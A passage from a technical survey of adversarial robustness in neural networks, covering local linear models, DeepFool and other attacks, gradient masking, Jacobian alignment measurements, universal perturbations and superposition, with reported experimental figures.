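Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. Suppose an attacker moves straight against the margin gradient $g$, and the margin after a distance $t$ is

$$m - \|g\|\,t + \tfrac12 h t^2 .$$

Let $r = m/\|g\|$ be the first-order distance and $c = hr/\|g\|$ the fraction of the slope that is lost over that distance. The margin reaches zero at

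$$t = r\;\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2c}}{c} .$$

For $c = 0.2$ the distance along this path is $1.13r$, and for $c = -0.2$, where the slope gets steeper, it is $0.92r$. If $c$ exceeds 0.5, the slope falls to zero before the path reaches the boundary, so a gradient step of any length fails, although another path may reach it.

In a ReLU network the second derivative is zero inside every region, so it gives no information about curvature over longer distances. Measuring that curvature requires comparing gradients a finite distance apart, as $\alpha$ does, or using a smooth activation. Qin and colleagues use softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, a smooth version of ReLU, in their main experiments. They cite earlier work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and others, which found that the loss curves most along its own gradient and that adversarial training reduces this curvature. The first finding agrees with Melamed and colleagues'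 measurements, in which the gradient changed much more along an adversarial direction than along a random one.

A local linear model can predict adversarial perturbations well and still be quite wrong about random noise, because curvature can matter more for noise. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard studied robustness to both in 2016. Under a linear model, noise has to be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as an adversarial perturbation to change the label. The quadratic term grows with the square of the distance, so it is about $d$ times as large at the longer distance. If it is 0.1% of the margin at distance $r$ in a typical direction, then for $d = 3{,}072$ it is about three times the margin at the distance where the linear model predicts that noise starts to change labels.

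### Linearising again after each step

An attack tests the linear model's prediction, because any label-changing perturbation shorter than the first-order distance shows that the network is less robust than predicted. *DeepFool* makes the comparison easy, since its first step is the perturbation that the local linear model predicts will change the label. If the label hasn't changed, it computes the Jacobian at the new point and takes another first-order step. Once it reaches the boundary, it lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to cross it.

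The table gives the average perturbation length as a share of the image's length, for six networks of that period. The optimisation method is the slower attack of Szegedy and colleagues. The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, with the smallest $\epsilon$ at which the network misclassified 90% of the images.

| Network | Dataset | *DeepFool* | Optimisation | One step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
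| LeNet | MNIST | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 11% | 12% | 39% |
| Network In Network | CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 12% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 3.9% | 13% |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.27% | not reported | 3.5% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.19% | not reported | 4.7% |

*DeepFool*'s repeated linearisation finds perturbations at least as short as those of a much slower search, so the Jacobian usually gives a good direction for the perturbation. One-step perturbations are 3.5 to 25 times longer, partly because a single $\epsilon$ had to change the prediction for 90% of the images and because a sign step isn't the best direction under the $\ell_2$ norm. If margins and gradient entries were normally distributed, an exactly linear two-class network would give a ratio of about 2.6. The ratios of 13 and 25 on ImageNet are well above this, which nonlinearity or gradients concentrated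 on few pixels could explain.

*DeepFool* notes that its algorithm is greedy and may miss the shortest perturbation. In the earlier example with two hidden units, the algorithm starts at $(1,2)$ and gets stuck in the flat region where both units are off, although a shorter step straight down would have changed the sign of the output.

The method also does worse against adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues found that *DeepFool* left such a network with 64.29% accuracy, while their strongest attack left about 49%. So for roughly 15% of the test images, repeated linearisation failed to find a perturbation that existed within the limit. Similar networks have low values of $\gamma$, but a linear method can still fail on a sizeable minority of inputs when a function is close to linear on average.

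### One step or many

If the loss were exactly linear within the allowed ball, a single full-size step would be the best possible attack, and more steps would not help. In practice, multi-step attacks succeed more often, which Melamed and colleagues interpret as evidence that standard classifiers aren't entirely linear at the mesoscopic scale.

A one-step attack can also fail on a network whose logits are exactly linear. Roth and colleagues point out that the gradient of the loss is only one combination of the Jacobian's rows, and may be a poor approximation to the direction in which the logits change fastest. An iterative attack resembles their method of finding that direction by alternating multiplications, and a single step corresponds to one round of that method. With more than two classes, the gradient may also point towards the wrong competing class. Using the gap between one-step and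 multi-step success to measure curvature therefore tends to overestimate it.

Qin and colleagues' results show that measured robustness can depend on which wrong class an attack targets. Their adversarially trained WRN-28-8 kept 53.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong attack that always targeted the wrong class with the highest current logit. When they attacked every class separately, accuracy fell to 48.79%. For a network trained to have a more linear loss, accuracy fell only from 52.99% to 51.13%.

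### Choosing the rival class

MALT, the attack of Melamed and colleagues, uses the local linear model only to rank the rival classes. It then targets the nine ranked nearest with APGD, a gradient attack that takes 100 steps and adjusts its step size as it runs. AutoAttack ranks rival classes by logit and runs four kinds of attack.

On five ImageNet networks, MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and on one to three more out of 5,000. Swin-L's accuracy was 59.90% under AutoAttack and 59.84% under MALT. On four CIFAR-100 networks, MALT succeeded on up to seven more images than AutoAttack out of 10,000, but its figures there are the best of five runs, so differences this small are weak evidence that MALT is the stronger attack.

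The saving in cost is much larger. MALT needs 100 backward passes to rank the classes and 1,800 passes for the nine attacks, or 1,900 in total. AutoAttack can need 9,727:

- 200 for an untargeted APGD attack.
- 1,800 for targeted APGD.
- 2,727 for FAB, which linearises the network at each step, much as *DeepFool* does.
- 5,000 for Square, a random search that uses no gradients.

Measured running times were shorter by a factor of about five on ImageNet and about 3.5 on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack's first attacks succeed on more images, so its slow attacks run on fewer.

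Most of the saving comes from running one kind of attack instead of four. On Swin-L, APGD attacks on nine classes chosen by logit leave 59.94% accuracy, with five more images still classified correctly than under MALT's ranking. MALT's successes are also more concentrated on its first-choice target than those of the logit ranking. The linear model therefore identifies the easiest target class better than the logits do, but this changes the outcome for few images in these tests. MALT's ranking might do slightly better with a different norm. Its formula comes from a lemma about $\ell_2$ perturbations, but the attacks have an $\ell_\infty$ limit, for which the correct norm of the gradient under the linear model is $\ell_1$.

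### Gradient masking

All these methods depend on informative gradients. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes gradient masking as any defence that works by making the gradient useless to an attack, for example because it is too small or noisy, or points the wrong way. The defender may do this unintentionally. Adversarial perturbations still exist, but methods that follow the gradient don't find them.

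A masked network can have a very large first-order distance. Suppose the margin is 1 and falls at a rate of 0.1 for a distance of 0.5, then at a rate of 10. The first-order distance is 10, but the margin reaches zero at a distance of about 0.6.

Goodfellow criticized CLEVER, a score that Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018 to estimate a lower bound on the size of adversarial perturbations. CLEVER computes the gradient's norm at many random points near the input and uses the largest values to estimate the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate of change in the neighbourhood. It then divides the margin by this constant to get the estimated distance. This estimate should be safer than the first-order distance, which relies on the gradient at one point.

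His counterexample starts with an undefended network $g$ and rounds each pixel before passing it on:

$$f(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\lceil 255\,x\rceil}{255} .$$

Images stored at 8 bits already have these values, so $h$ leaves them unchanged, and $f$ and $g$ give the same label to every such image. Any 8-bit adversarial example for $g$ therefore also fools $f$. But $h$ is a step function, so the gradient of $f$ is zero at almost every point, and random sampling will almost surely find only zero gradients. The first-order distance is then infinite, and CLEVER treats the network as constant and extremely robust.

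Goodfellow replaces each jump in the staircase with a steep ramp to answer the objection that CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks. The ramps make the function continuous, and they can be narrow enough that the chance of sampling a point on one is as small as desired.

For images, the ramps have to be extremely narrow. His illustration has ramps a fifth as wide as the steps. At a random point in a high-dimensional image space, about a fifth of the pixels would be on a ramp, where the slope is 5, and CLEVER would measure a gradient roughly twice as long as that of $g$. For 1,000 samples in 3,072 dimensions to miss every ramp, the ramps must take up well under a three-millionth of each step. The counterexample is valid in exact arithmetic, but single-precision rounding would turn such ramps back into jumps.

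Rounding can cause a similar problem even without a staircase function. In single precision, a sigmoid unit with an input above about 17 outputs exactly 1, and the usual formula for its slope gives exactly 0. Goodfellow notes that such saturation had already interfered with tests of defences. CLEVER's output doesn't show when this has happened, so a user who sees a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate failed.

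*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score uses logits, which avoids saturation in the final conversion to probabilities, and that sampling many nearby points is likely to reach beyond a small masked area around the input. It acknowledges that non-differentiable layers remain a problem. The reply is reasonable for masking at the output or very close to the input, but it doesn't address saturated units inside the network. Random sampling may also miss a narrow steep direction that an attacker could find.

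### Checks for masking

The most direct check for masking is to remove its suspected cause. In the staircase example, this means computing gradients through $g$ alone and testing the resulting perturbations on $f$. This works only if one knows where the masking comes from.

Another way to test the approximation is to increase the allowed perturbation. If the logits were linear in the input, the cross-entropy loss would keep rising along a gradient step, so a long enough step would always change the label. *DeepFool* reports that on some datasets the one-step attack couldn't fool every image even with a very large $\epsilon$, which suggests that the gradient at the input is misleading for some images.

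Comparing weak and strong attacks helps when the cause is unknown. If more steps, more random starting points or more target classes lower the accuracy sharply, the weaker attack overstated the network's robustness. Qin and colleagues suggest that a 5.64-point drop in an adversarially trained network's accuracy under increasingly strong attacks could indicate some gradient masking. As noted above, part of such a drop can come from the choice of rival class. An attack that uses no gradients, such as Square, avoids gradient masking, but it may fail because random search is inefficient.

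Measures of linearity can also help detect gradient masking. In the example with the sudden drop, $\alpha$ jumps to 99 once the path reaches the steep part. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes treating masking as a matter of degree and looks for metrics that would reveal it without a custom attack for each network. According to an explanation it cites, masking follows one-step adversarial training because the training objective has a degenerate minimum where a linear function no longer approximates the loss reliably. The network learns to defeat the one-step attack by making the attack's linear prediction of the loss wrong.

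### Language models

For language models, the inputs are sequences of tokens, which the model converts to vectors called embeddings. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, shows that one can write the output of several open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, as a linear function of these embeddings. The method freezes the nonlinear parts of the computation at the values they take for a given input. These are the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each activation. Differentiating what remains gives a "detached Jacobian" $J^+$, with one matrix for each input token, and

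$$y = \sum_i J_i^+(x)\, x_i .$$

The relative error is about $10^{-6}$ in single precision. The ordinary Jacobian doesn't reproduce the output in this way.

Reconstructing a network's output at a single input does not test how well a local linear model predicts the output at perturbed inputs. For example, the Swish activation is $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. At $z = 1$, its output is 0.731 and its derivative is 0.928. Holding $\sigma$ fixed at its value there gives a slope of 0.731, which reproduces the output exactly. If $z$ rises to 1.1, the output increases by 0.094. The derivative predicts an increase of 0.093, while the frozen slope predicts only 0.073.

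Golden writes that the detached Jacobian will be extremely different a short distance away because the function is highly curved. He adds that this matters less for language models because their inputs are discrete tokens. The detached Jacobian may well help to interpret a model, but it shouldn't be used to estimate a first-order distance.

*Transformer Field Theory* (2026) tests first-order predictions in GPT-2-type models. The experiments change the model's internal state at one layer and one token position, then compare the resulting change in a logit difference with the predicted change. In the main example, the model completes a list of capitals ending in "The capital of Spain is", and the output is the logit for "Madrid" minus the logit for "London". For perturbations at the last prompt token after layer 7, the deviation from a straight line was mostly below 20% of the predicted change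 across the perturbation sizes tested. The combined effect of two perturbations also matched the sum of their separate effects to within about 20%.

At other layers and positions, some results were close to linear and at least one was strongly nonlinear. The perturbations enter partway through the model, so they test the linear approximation only for the later layers. An input perturbation would also pass through the earlier ones.

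## Measurements of the Jacobians of trained networks

If a trained network's Jacobian behaved like a random matrix, its margin gradients would be nearly perpendicular to the difference between any two examples. One can calculate the typical deviation from perpendicular and compare it with measurements.

### The random-direction benchmark

Suppose one unit vector in $d$ dimensions is fixed and another is equally likely to point in any direction. If the first axis lies along the fixed vector, the cosine between the two vectors is the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of the random vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the squared cosine averages $1/d$ and the root-mean-square cosine is $1/\sqrt d$. The average magnitude of the cosine is a little smaller, about $0.80/\sqrt d$ in high dimensions.

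| $d$ | Example | Root-mean-square cosine | Average magnitude | Largest 5% of magnitudes are above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Small synthetic data | 0.289 | 0.235 | 0.55 |
| 784 | MNIST | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.070 |
| 268,203 | Colour image of 299 × 299 pixels | 0.0019 | 0.0015 | 0.0038 |

A measured cosine far above this benchmark shows that the gradient and the class difference aren't independent random directions. A cosine close to it is weaker evidence, because two structured vectors can also be nearly perpendicular. Neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be similar, so the difference between two images is mostly smooth. A gradient of mostly fine-grained noise would have a small cosine with that difference even if training had determined every entry of the gradient. Conversely, independent vectors that both lie mostly in the same $k$ dimensions have a typical cosine of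 $1/\sqrt k$, which can be much larger than $1/\sqrt d$.

The sign of the cosine is also informative. Random cosines are negative half the time, but an accurate network's margin must, on balance, fall as the input moves towards the rival class.

### Linear networks

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) first tested the theory in *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* on the data of Theorem 6. Each example is the sum of a random matrix's columns, each multiplied by $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the sign given to the last column. They multiplied every column except the last by 5, which doesn't affect the prediction, and trained linear networks with 3,000 hidden units.

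A linear network has the same margin gradient at every input. Let $\theta_1$ be the angle between this gradient and the last column, $a_d$, which is half the difference between two examples that differ only in their last sign. The theorem predicts that $|\cos\theta_1|$ equals $\phi$, the ratio of the length of the part of $a_d$ perpendicular to the other columns to the length of $a_d$. Those columns are random and independent of $a_d$, so $\phi$ has the same distribution as the absolute value of the cosine between two random directions, even though the data completely determine the gradient.

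For $d = 12$, Gao and colleagues report ten runs with 100% training accuracy. In nine, the cosine was between 0.17 and 0.60 and within 0.042 of $\phi$. Of a further 50 runs, 20 reached 100% accuracy, and 18 of these produced weights close to the predicted direction. For these 18, $|\cos\theta_1|$ averaged 0.365 and $\phi$ averaged 0.328.

The 18 networks agree largely because a gradient that points in the predicted direction has a cosine of $\phi$ by definition. The informative result is that 18 of the 20 accurate networks learned this direction, even though cross-entropy training doesn't require the exact outputs that the theorem assumes.

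In the one exception among the first ten runs, the network labelled every training example correctly without learning the predicted direction. Its $\phi$ was 0.07 but its cosine was 0.78, so its boundary was about ten times as far from the class means as predicted. Some training examples may be much closer to the boundary than the class means are.

The average $\phi$ of 0.328 is higher than the 0.235 expected for random directions, probably because Gao and colleagues kept only the accurate runs. When $\phi$ is small, the classes are close together along the direction that separates them cleanly, and 20 epochs of training may not be enough to find that direction.

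In *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) plot the averages for nine values of $d$ from 7 to 17, and the measured cosines stay close to the predicted ones throughout. The benchmark falls only from 0.38 to 0.24 over this range, so the plot supports the formula for $\phi$ more than it supports scaling with $1/\sqrt d$. Larger dimensions are hard to test this way because each added dimension doubles the number of examples.

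### Small ReLU networks

Gao and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer at $d = 12$. They took two examples that differ only in the last sign and measured the cosine between the margin gradient and the examples' difference at ten points on the line between them. Over 50 accurate networks, the cosine's average magnitude was between 0.327 and 0.328 at every point. This is about 40% higher than the average magnitude for random directions, 0.235, which is a fairer comparison than the root-mean-square benchmark of 0.289. As with the linear networks, selecting accurate runs could account for the stronger alignment.

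The average hardly changes along the line, which suggests that these networks are almost linear there. This is unsurprising, since a linear function can solve the task.

At $d = 17$, they attacked ten inputs from each class. The perturbations had average lengths of 15.5% and 14.6% of the length of $a_d$, and the average cosines were 0.153 and 0.150. The relative length and the cosine would be equal for a linear function that ignores the other columns. The match is therefore good evidence for the local linear model on this task, but it would be just as close if the gradient were not random.

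### MNIST

Two real digits can differ in position and handwriting as well as in class, so Gao and colleagues made their own image pairs for MNIST. They trained a small convolutional network for two epochs, took images of a 7, and erased enough of the upper left stroke that the network labeled the result a 1.

At the original 7, the cosine between the margin gradient and the difference between the two images had a magnitude of 0.22 to 0.33 for the five pairs. This is six to nine times the benchmark of 0.036, so the two directions are not independent here. All five cosines had the sign that an accurate network needs.

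The choice of pairs probably makes the cosines larger than they would be for two real digits. Gao and colleagues counted an altered image as a 1 when the network classified it as a 1, so every pair gives a direction in which the margin falls quickly enough to change the label. The altered pixels are also near the middle of the image, and if the gradient is concentrated there too, fewer than 784 dimensions are relevant. But even with only 100 relevant dimensions, the benchmark would be 0.1, less than half the smallest measured cosine.

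They also attacked each 7 to make the network label it as a 1. The table compares the length of the resulting perturbation with two predictions. The first is the cosine, which the path-integral argument predicts should match the perturbation's length divided by the distance between the two images. The second, $M$, is the total change in the margin along the straight line between the images, divided by the length of the gradient at the 7.

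| Pair | Cosine at the 7 | Perturbation length as a share of the distance | $M$ | Perturbation length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

If the altered image is barely classified as a 1, its margin is close to zero and $M$ is roughly the first-order distance from the 7. For four of the five images, $M$ is within 14% of the perturbation's length. The local linear model therefore seems to predict distances fairly well for this network, even though the network's gradients aren't random. The exception is the fourth image, whose perturbation is more than twice as long as $M$. Gao and colleagues suggest that approximation errors or a suboptimal attack could explain this. They used the fast gradient sign method, which isn't designed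 to find the shortest perturbation in the $\ell_2$ norm.

The paper divides the perturbation's length by half the distance between the images, the point where the minimum-distance rule would change its output, and describes this ratio as approximately equal to the cosine. With that divisor, the ratios are 0.25, 0.69, 0.57, 0.82 and 0.81, and only the first is close to the cosine. Dividing by the full distance is better if the network's boundary is near the altered image.

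The cosine also changes along the line from the original 7 to the altered image. In four experiments, its magnitude was 0.16 to 0.40 at the original 7, peaked slightly higher 20% to 40% of the way along, and averaged 0.12 to 0.28 over the whole line. At the altered image, it was 0.02 to 0.07 in three of the four experiments, close to what random directions would give. The altered images don't resemble anything in the training data, so training may align the gradient mainly near real digits.

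### ImageNet

For ImageNet, Gao and colleagues used Inception-ResNet-v2, a large convolutional network. They paired each of four pictures of English springers with the closest picture of an Afghan hound and measured the cosine at 11 points on the line between them. Most of the 44 cosines have a magnitude of a few thousandths or less, and their root-mean-square over all 44 is 0.0051. If the inputs are colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, the benchmark is 0.0019, so the measured value is 2.7 times as large.

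The excess comes from the blended images in the middle of the line. At the eight real images, no cosine has a magnitude above 0.0022, and four are positive and four negative, which is what random directions would give. At the halfway points, the four cosines range from −0.0057 to −0.0199, three to ten times the benchmark, and all have the sign that accuracy requires. On MNIST, by contrast, the cosines were already well above the benchmark at the real image. (The paper prints an average of −0.0348 for the second pair, but the values in its column average −0.0011.)

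The gradient's length also changes along the line. If it stayed the same as at the springer image, the gradient would need an average cosine of 0.017 to 0.040 with the line to explain how fast the margin falls. The measured cosines average only 0.001 to 0.003, so the gradient must be roughly 8 to 17 times as long between the images as at the springer image, which contradicts the assumption that its length is about the same everywhere. If the gradient stays short along the attacker's path, the network is about ten times as robust as the cosines alone suggest.

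To get the springers classified as Afghan hounds, the attack used perturbations of 5.9% to 7.2% of half the distance between the images. (For the first two pairs, the November 2025 version of the paper gives ratios of 0.0722 and 0.0828, but the lengths and distances it reports give 0.059 and 0.072.) The perturbations are probably well above the minimum size, because all four have nearly the same length, between 5.80 and 5.87, which suggests that the attack's step size determined it. If the margins at the two ends of the line are equal and opposite, an attacker needs only half the change used to calculate $M$, and the perturbations are 1.5 to 4 times as long as predicted.

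The random-Jacobian assumption therefore predicts roughly the right cosine for these ImageNet pictures but far too small a cosine on MNIST. However, the ImageNet evidence is limited to four pairs from two classes and a single network. The hound closest to the springer in pixel distance may also differ from it mainly in the background, which an accurate network should ignore.

### Directions shared by many inputs

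Gradients can look random relative to one class difference and still resemble each other. One way to measure this is the average gradient outer product,

$$G = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla m(x_i)\,\nabla m(x_i)^\top ,$$

where $m$ is a margin and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are inputs. An eigenvector of $G$ with a large eigenvalue is a direction in which the margin is sensitive at many inputs. Equivalently, one can put the gradients side by side in a matrix, whose squared singular values, divided by $n$, are the eigenvalues of $G$. If the gradients at 10,000 MNIST images were independent random directions of equal length, the smallest singular value would be about 56% of the largest.

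*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) collected vectors perpendicular to the decision boundaries of trained networks near many images. Under the local linear model, these vectors point along the margin gradients. The singular values of the matrix of these vectors fell off quickly. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found the same for one-step adversarial perturbations of the MNIST test images. After adversarial training, the singular values fell off more slowly, so the perturbations had less in common.

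Some of this similarity would occur in any nearly linear classifier. In a linear softmax classifier with ten classes, every gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a combination of ten weight vectors with coefficients that sum to zero, so all the gradients lie in a space of at most nine dimensions.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also showed that a single perturbation can change a network's predicted labels for most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images and, whenever the current perturbation doesn't change an image's label, uses *DeepFool* to find the smallest addition that does. It then adds this to the perturbation and scales the total back to the permitted size. For six ImageNet networks and an $\ell_2$ limit of about 4% of the average image's length, the perturbations changed the labels of 82% to 90% of validation images. A perturbation computed from 500 training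 images, fewer than one per class, still changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of validation images.

These perturbations are about 21 times as long as the average *DeepFool* perturbation for GoogLeNet and 15 times as long for CaffeNet. This clearly shows that the gradients at different images are not independent. If they were, any fixed direction would act like random noise on most images, and under the local linear model the perturbation would have to be about 388 times as long as an adversarial one, roughly the length of the image itself.

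Random networks with one hidden layer also have universal perturbations, so the existence of shared directions doesn't show that training created them. The transfer of perturbations between networks is better evidence. A perturbation made for VGG-19 changed the labels of at least 53% of images on each of five other networks, and the lowest rate for any pair of networks was 39%. Random initial weights can't explain this, because different networks start from different weights. The networks must have acquired similar directions from the data or from their shared use of convolutions.

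There are also many such directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained five different perturbations for GoogLeNet by reordering the training images, and the cosine between any two was at most 0.1. Each perturbation mostly pushes images into a few dominant labels. One would expect this if some rows of the Jacobian are similar across images, because a step along such a row raises the same logit for all of them.

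*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) computes universal perturbations directly from Jacobians. The method searches for the perturbation of a given size that most changes a hidden layer's outputs, using a version of the alternating multiplication that Roth and colleagues use.

The Jacobian may not be the whole explanation, however. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) found that cross-sections of the decision boundaries of CaffeNet and a CIFAR-10 network were comparatively flat in random directions but strongly curved in the direction of a universal perturbation. The algorithm that computes these perturbations isn't designed to find curved boundaries. If the boundary bends towards many images in the same directions, moving in those directions reaches it sooner than the linear model predicts.

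### Gradients that resemble the image

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues observed that the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks loosely resemble the input image, while those of ordinary networks look much noisier (as reported by Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019, in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*).

Etmann and colleagues related this resemblance to the first-order distance in 2019. For a ReLU network, the margin over the second-ranked class is $g \cdot x + \beta$, where $g$ is the margin gradient and $\beta$ collects the effects of the biases. Dividing by the length of the gradient gives

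$$r(x) \;\le\; \frac{|g\cdot x|}{\|g\|} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|} .$$

The first term is the alignment, which is the length of the input multiplied by the cosine of its angle with the gradient. Chan and colleagues quote the bound with a positive constant in place of $|\beta|$. For a two-class network without biases, the bound becomes the equality $r(x) = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$ that Bartlett and colleagues use.

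The bound limits how robust a nearly linear network with a random gradient can be, but the limit isn't very strict at the perturbation sizes people usually test. Suppose a network without biases classifies a CIFAR-sized image whose pixels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, giving it a length of about 32. A first-order $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 requires a cosine of only 0.016 between the gradient and the image, slightly below the benchmark of 0.018. To withstand changes of 8/255 to every pixel, a network whose gradient entries are normally distributed needs a cosine of about 0.043, or 2.4 times the benchmark. A gradient with that cosine would still look like noise, so a visible resemblance to the image indicates more alignment than this level of robustness requires.

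Alignment isn't sufficient for robustness either. The bound is an upper limit on the first-order distance, and the true distance can be shorter if the network is curved. Chan and colleagues report Etmann's finding that the connection is strict for linear models but weaker for nonlinear ones.

The cosine has the advantage of not depending on the scale of the logits. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, found that adversarial training also shrinks the gap between the two highest logits in ResNet-18, with many gaps near zero and few above five. Comparing gradient lengths alone would therefore overstate how much adversarial training increases the first-order distance. Among the images that an adversarially trained network classifies, those with larger gaps are much more likely to withstand an attack,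 as expected from the formula if gradient lengths don't vary too much. The ordinary networks had 0% accuracy under attack, despite their larger gaps.

### Superposition

A gradient can also look random because a network represents many features at once. In superposition, a layer with $m$ units represents more than $m$ features by giving each one a direction that isn't quite perpendicular to the others. This works well if only a few features are present in an input, because the interference between them is then small. But an attacker can slightly activate many features in a combination whose interference adds up.

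Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, study this in a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b) .$$

The network's Jacobian is $D\,W^\top W$, where $D$ is the mask of active outputs. If output $i$ is active, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product between the directions of features $i$ and $j$, so the interference between features is exactly the off-diagonal part of the Jacobian.

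If the 100 directions were random unit vectors in 20 dimensions, their inner products would have a typical magnitude of $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$, and each active row would have a length of about $\sqrt{1 + 99/20} \approx 2.4$. Without superposition the length would be 1, so superposition would let an $\ell_2$ perturbation of the same size change the reconstruction of a feature about 2.4 times as much. Every off-diagonal entry would look like noise, although each belongs to a feature that the network uses.

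Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such models and varied how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability to one-step attacks whose size was 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability dipped when the model arranged features in opposite pairs, possibly because this arrangement shortens the rows of the Jacobian. Each row then has only two nonzero entries, 1 and −1, and a length of 1.4, whereas 40 random directions in 20 dimensions would give rows of length 1.7.

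Changing how often features occur also changes the data, which complicates the comparison. Adversarial training avoids this problem because the data can stay the same. It reduced superposition, and in the two models the paper compares in detail, the average interference was half as large in the robust one. But the robust models were often less vulnerable than other models with as much superposition, so the amount alone doesn't determine robustness.

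The evidence from real networks is more indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features at a time, on ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet. The more robust the network, the smaller the reconstruction error at a given number of active features. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes the network discard information, leaving simpler activations that are easier to reconstruct regardless of superposition. They also acknowledge that they can't test whether superposition causes the fragility, because they can't change it directly in a real network.

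Stevinson presents superposition as a complement to explanations based on the data or the architecture. A different form of compression could contribute to the shared directions described above. Barsbey et al. show that when a network is compressible at the level of whole neurons or of the spectrum of its weights, a few directions in its representations can become highly sensitive, whereas in the random-Jacobian model sensitivity is spread evenly over all directions.

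### Dependence on the input dimension

A random Jacobian also predicts how vulnerability grows with image size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive the prediction from the gradient of the loss. To first order, a perturbation of $\ell_p$ size $\epsilon_p$ can raise the loss by $\epsilon_p\,\|\nabla \ell\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Keeping the change per pixel at a fixed size $\epsilon_\infty$ means setting $\epsilon_p = \epsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$. If the gradient's entries have a typical size $s$, then $\|\nabla\ell\|_q$ is about $d^{1/q}s$, and the rise in the loss is about

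$$\epsilon_\infty\, d^{1/p}\, d^{1/q}\, s = \epsilon_\infty\, d\, s$$

in every norm. Standard initialisation gives each of the $d$ weights into a unit a variance of $1/d$, so $s$ is about $1/\sqrt d$ and the rise grows like $\sqrt d$. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth proportional to $d$ because they held the size of the weights fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the $\sqrt d$ rule for untrained networks with a wide range of architectures, including convolutional ones.

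They report that the dependence on dimension persists after both ordinary and adversarial training but weakens and eventually vanishes as regularisation gets stronger. They also find a one-to-one relationship between the average length of the loss gradient and adversarial vulnerability, which supports the first-order approximation.

The growth of gradient norms with dimension after training is more informative than the $\sqrt d$ growth at initialisation. If a classifier's weights line up with the data, enlarging the images needn't make it more fragile, as Tanay and Griffin found with linear SVMs on enlarged MNIST digits. Growth that persists after training therefore suggests that part of the gradient is still unrelated to the data. This part may come from the initial weights. Enlarging an image adds directions in which the data hardly vary, and by the theorem of Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi,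 the initial weights survive in those directions unless regularisation shrinks them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observe that gradient norms differ markedly between training and test images, and suggest that away from the training set networks may revert to gradients like those at initialisation.

Earlier theories explained this vulnerability by properties of the data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that Gilmer and colleagues and Shafahi and colleagues assumed data spread fairly evenly over all input dimensions, for example on concentric spheres. Natural images aren't spread this way, because neighbouring pixels become more strongly correlated as resolution increases. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that higher resolution should make classification easier, and that the explanation must therefore lie in the classifiers.

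The *DeepFool* results described earlier allow a rough comparison across datasets. For a random linear function, the average distance to the boundary is $0.80/\sqrt d$ times the input's length.

| Dataset | Random linear function | *DeepFool* on trained networks | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 2.9% | 11% and 20% | 3.9 and 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4% | 2.3% and 3.0% | 1.6 and 2.1 |
| ImageNet | 0.21% | 0.19% and 0.27% | 0.9 and 1.3 |

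The trained networks are several times more robust than the random function on MNIST and about equally robust on ImageNet, which fits the cosines that Gao and colleagues measured. The close match on ImageNet may be partly a coincidence. Training tends to lengthen the distance by increasing the margins, but an attacker can choose among 999 other classes, which shortens it. The datasets and architectures also differ in much more than dimension.

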